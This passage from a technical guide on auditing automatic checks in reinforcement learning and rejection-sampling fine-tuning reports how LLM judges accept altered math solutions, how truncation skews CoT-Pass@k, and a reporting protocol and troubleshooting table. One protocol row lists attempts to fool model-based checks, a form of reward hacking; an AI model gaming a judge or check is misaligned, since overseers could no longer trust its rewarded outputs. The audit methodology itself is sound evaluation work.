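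The original judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that assessed each solution several times. On two sets of AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model matched or exceeded the pass@k of a version trained with reinforcement learning, given enough attempts. The trained version had a higher CoT-Pass@k at every *k* up to 1,024.

That conclusion depends on whether the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by altering 720 correct solutions in known ways. The table shows how often each judge accepted the altered solutions. The last column is for the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

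| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer's value changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody checked whether later steps used the changed number, and a judge may reasonably ignore a harmless slip. The last row is more troubling because the two larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the same wrong value appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to rely heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

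CoT-Pass@k also adds little for newer models. With 64 attempts, it was 19.7 points below pass@k on average for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points below for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. A problem counts as solved if the judge approves at least one of its correct answers, and the newer models often had dozens per problem. For a dataset audit, the share of accepted solutions with sound reasoning is more informative, because training uses every accepted solution.

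Before trusting a judge, an auditor can repeat this test with a few hundred altered solutions. The auditor should also count unfinished verdicts separately. One judge ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its assessments of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. Taşaltı and colleagues calculate that this could explain up to 93% of the gap measured with that judge between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k for models in thinking mode.

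### When to repeat the audit

An audit of a single-round dataset stays valid because the dataset does not change. In repeated rounds, the model may start writing answers in forms that the check handles differently, so an earlier audit may no longer apply. In the reinforcement learning runs by Xu and colleagues, about half of the training problems had produced at least one false rejection by the end. That count is cumulative, so it does not prove that the check became less accurate. Gupta and Joshi treat such a decline in accuracy as a hypothesis for checks that use reference answers, because the main evidence comes from judges that do not use them.

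An auditor could detect drift by taking a new sample of rejected solutions from each round, but should compare false rejection rates, not the share of rejected solutions that are correct. If the check always rejects 15% of correct solutions, that share rises from 12% to 38% as the model's true accuracy goes from 47% to 80%, only because the model writes fewer wrong solutions.

### What to report

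In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Most of it also applies to RFT.

| Item in the protocol | Use in RFT |
|---|---|
| The check's name, version and settings, and separately those of the evaluation check | Applies unchanged |
| Both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Measure once per round |
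| Whether errors are random or systematic | Break down false rejections by answer type and method |
| Attempts to fool model-based checks | Most useful for reward models, judges and repeated rounds |
| A trusted reward alongside the training reward | Use the hand-checked accuracy of accepted solutions |
| Pass@1 with pass@k, variation between runs, final and best checkpoints | Applies unchanged |
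| Baselines with random or format-only rewards | Train on equally many randomly chosen samples instead |
| Several model families, benchmarks newer than the model, results by problem and category | Applies unchanged |
| Accuracy of rewards that use no reference answers | Applies only if, for example, a majority vote replaces the reference answer |
| Audited reference answers, published verdicts and code | Publish the rejected samples too |

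An RFT report should add coverage by difficulty and the number of methods per problem, which the protocol doesn't list.

The protocol also allows a single figure in place of the two error rates, equal to 1 minus their sum. This figure is a poor summary for RFT. A check that rejects 15% of correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones scores 0.85, and so does a check that rejects no correct solutions and accepts 15% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, every solution the first check accepts is correct, while 94% of those the second accepts are wrong.

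### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems have low coverage, and their rejected solutions really are wrong | Too few attempts | Draw more samples for those problems, up to a cap |
| One answer type has a low acceptance rate, and many of its rejected solutions are correct | The check cannot parse or match the answers | Improve the parsing, then recheck rejected answers |
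| Nearly all samples for a problem agree on one rejected answer | A wrong reference answer or a shared misconception | Check the reference answer |
| Many rejected solutions stop before giving an answer | The length limit | Continue the unfinished solutions |
| Accepted solutions to hard problems contain unsupported jumps to the answer | Lucky guesses or memorised answers | Check whether the answer depends on a flawed step |
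| Correct solutions use one method even before filtering | The model seldom writes any other | Ask for several strategies before solving |
| Other methods appear among correct samples but rarely among accepted ones | The filter favours the common method | Recheck rejected solutions by method, and use scores only within a method |
| The data contain several methods, but the trained model uses one | Training has narrowed the model | Rotate the training target among methods |
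| Pass@k falls over successive rounds | Small losses are adding up | Keep older samples and stop at an earlier round |
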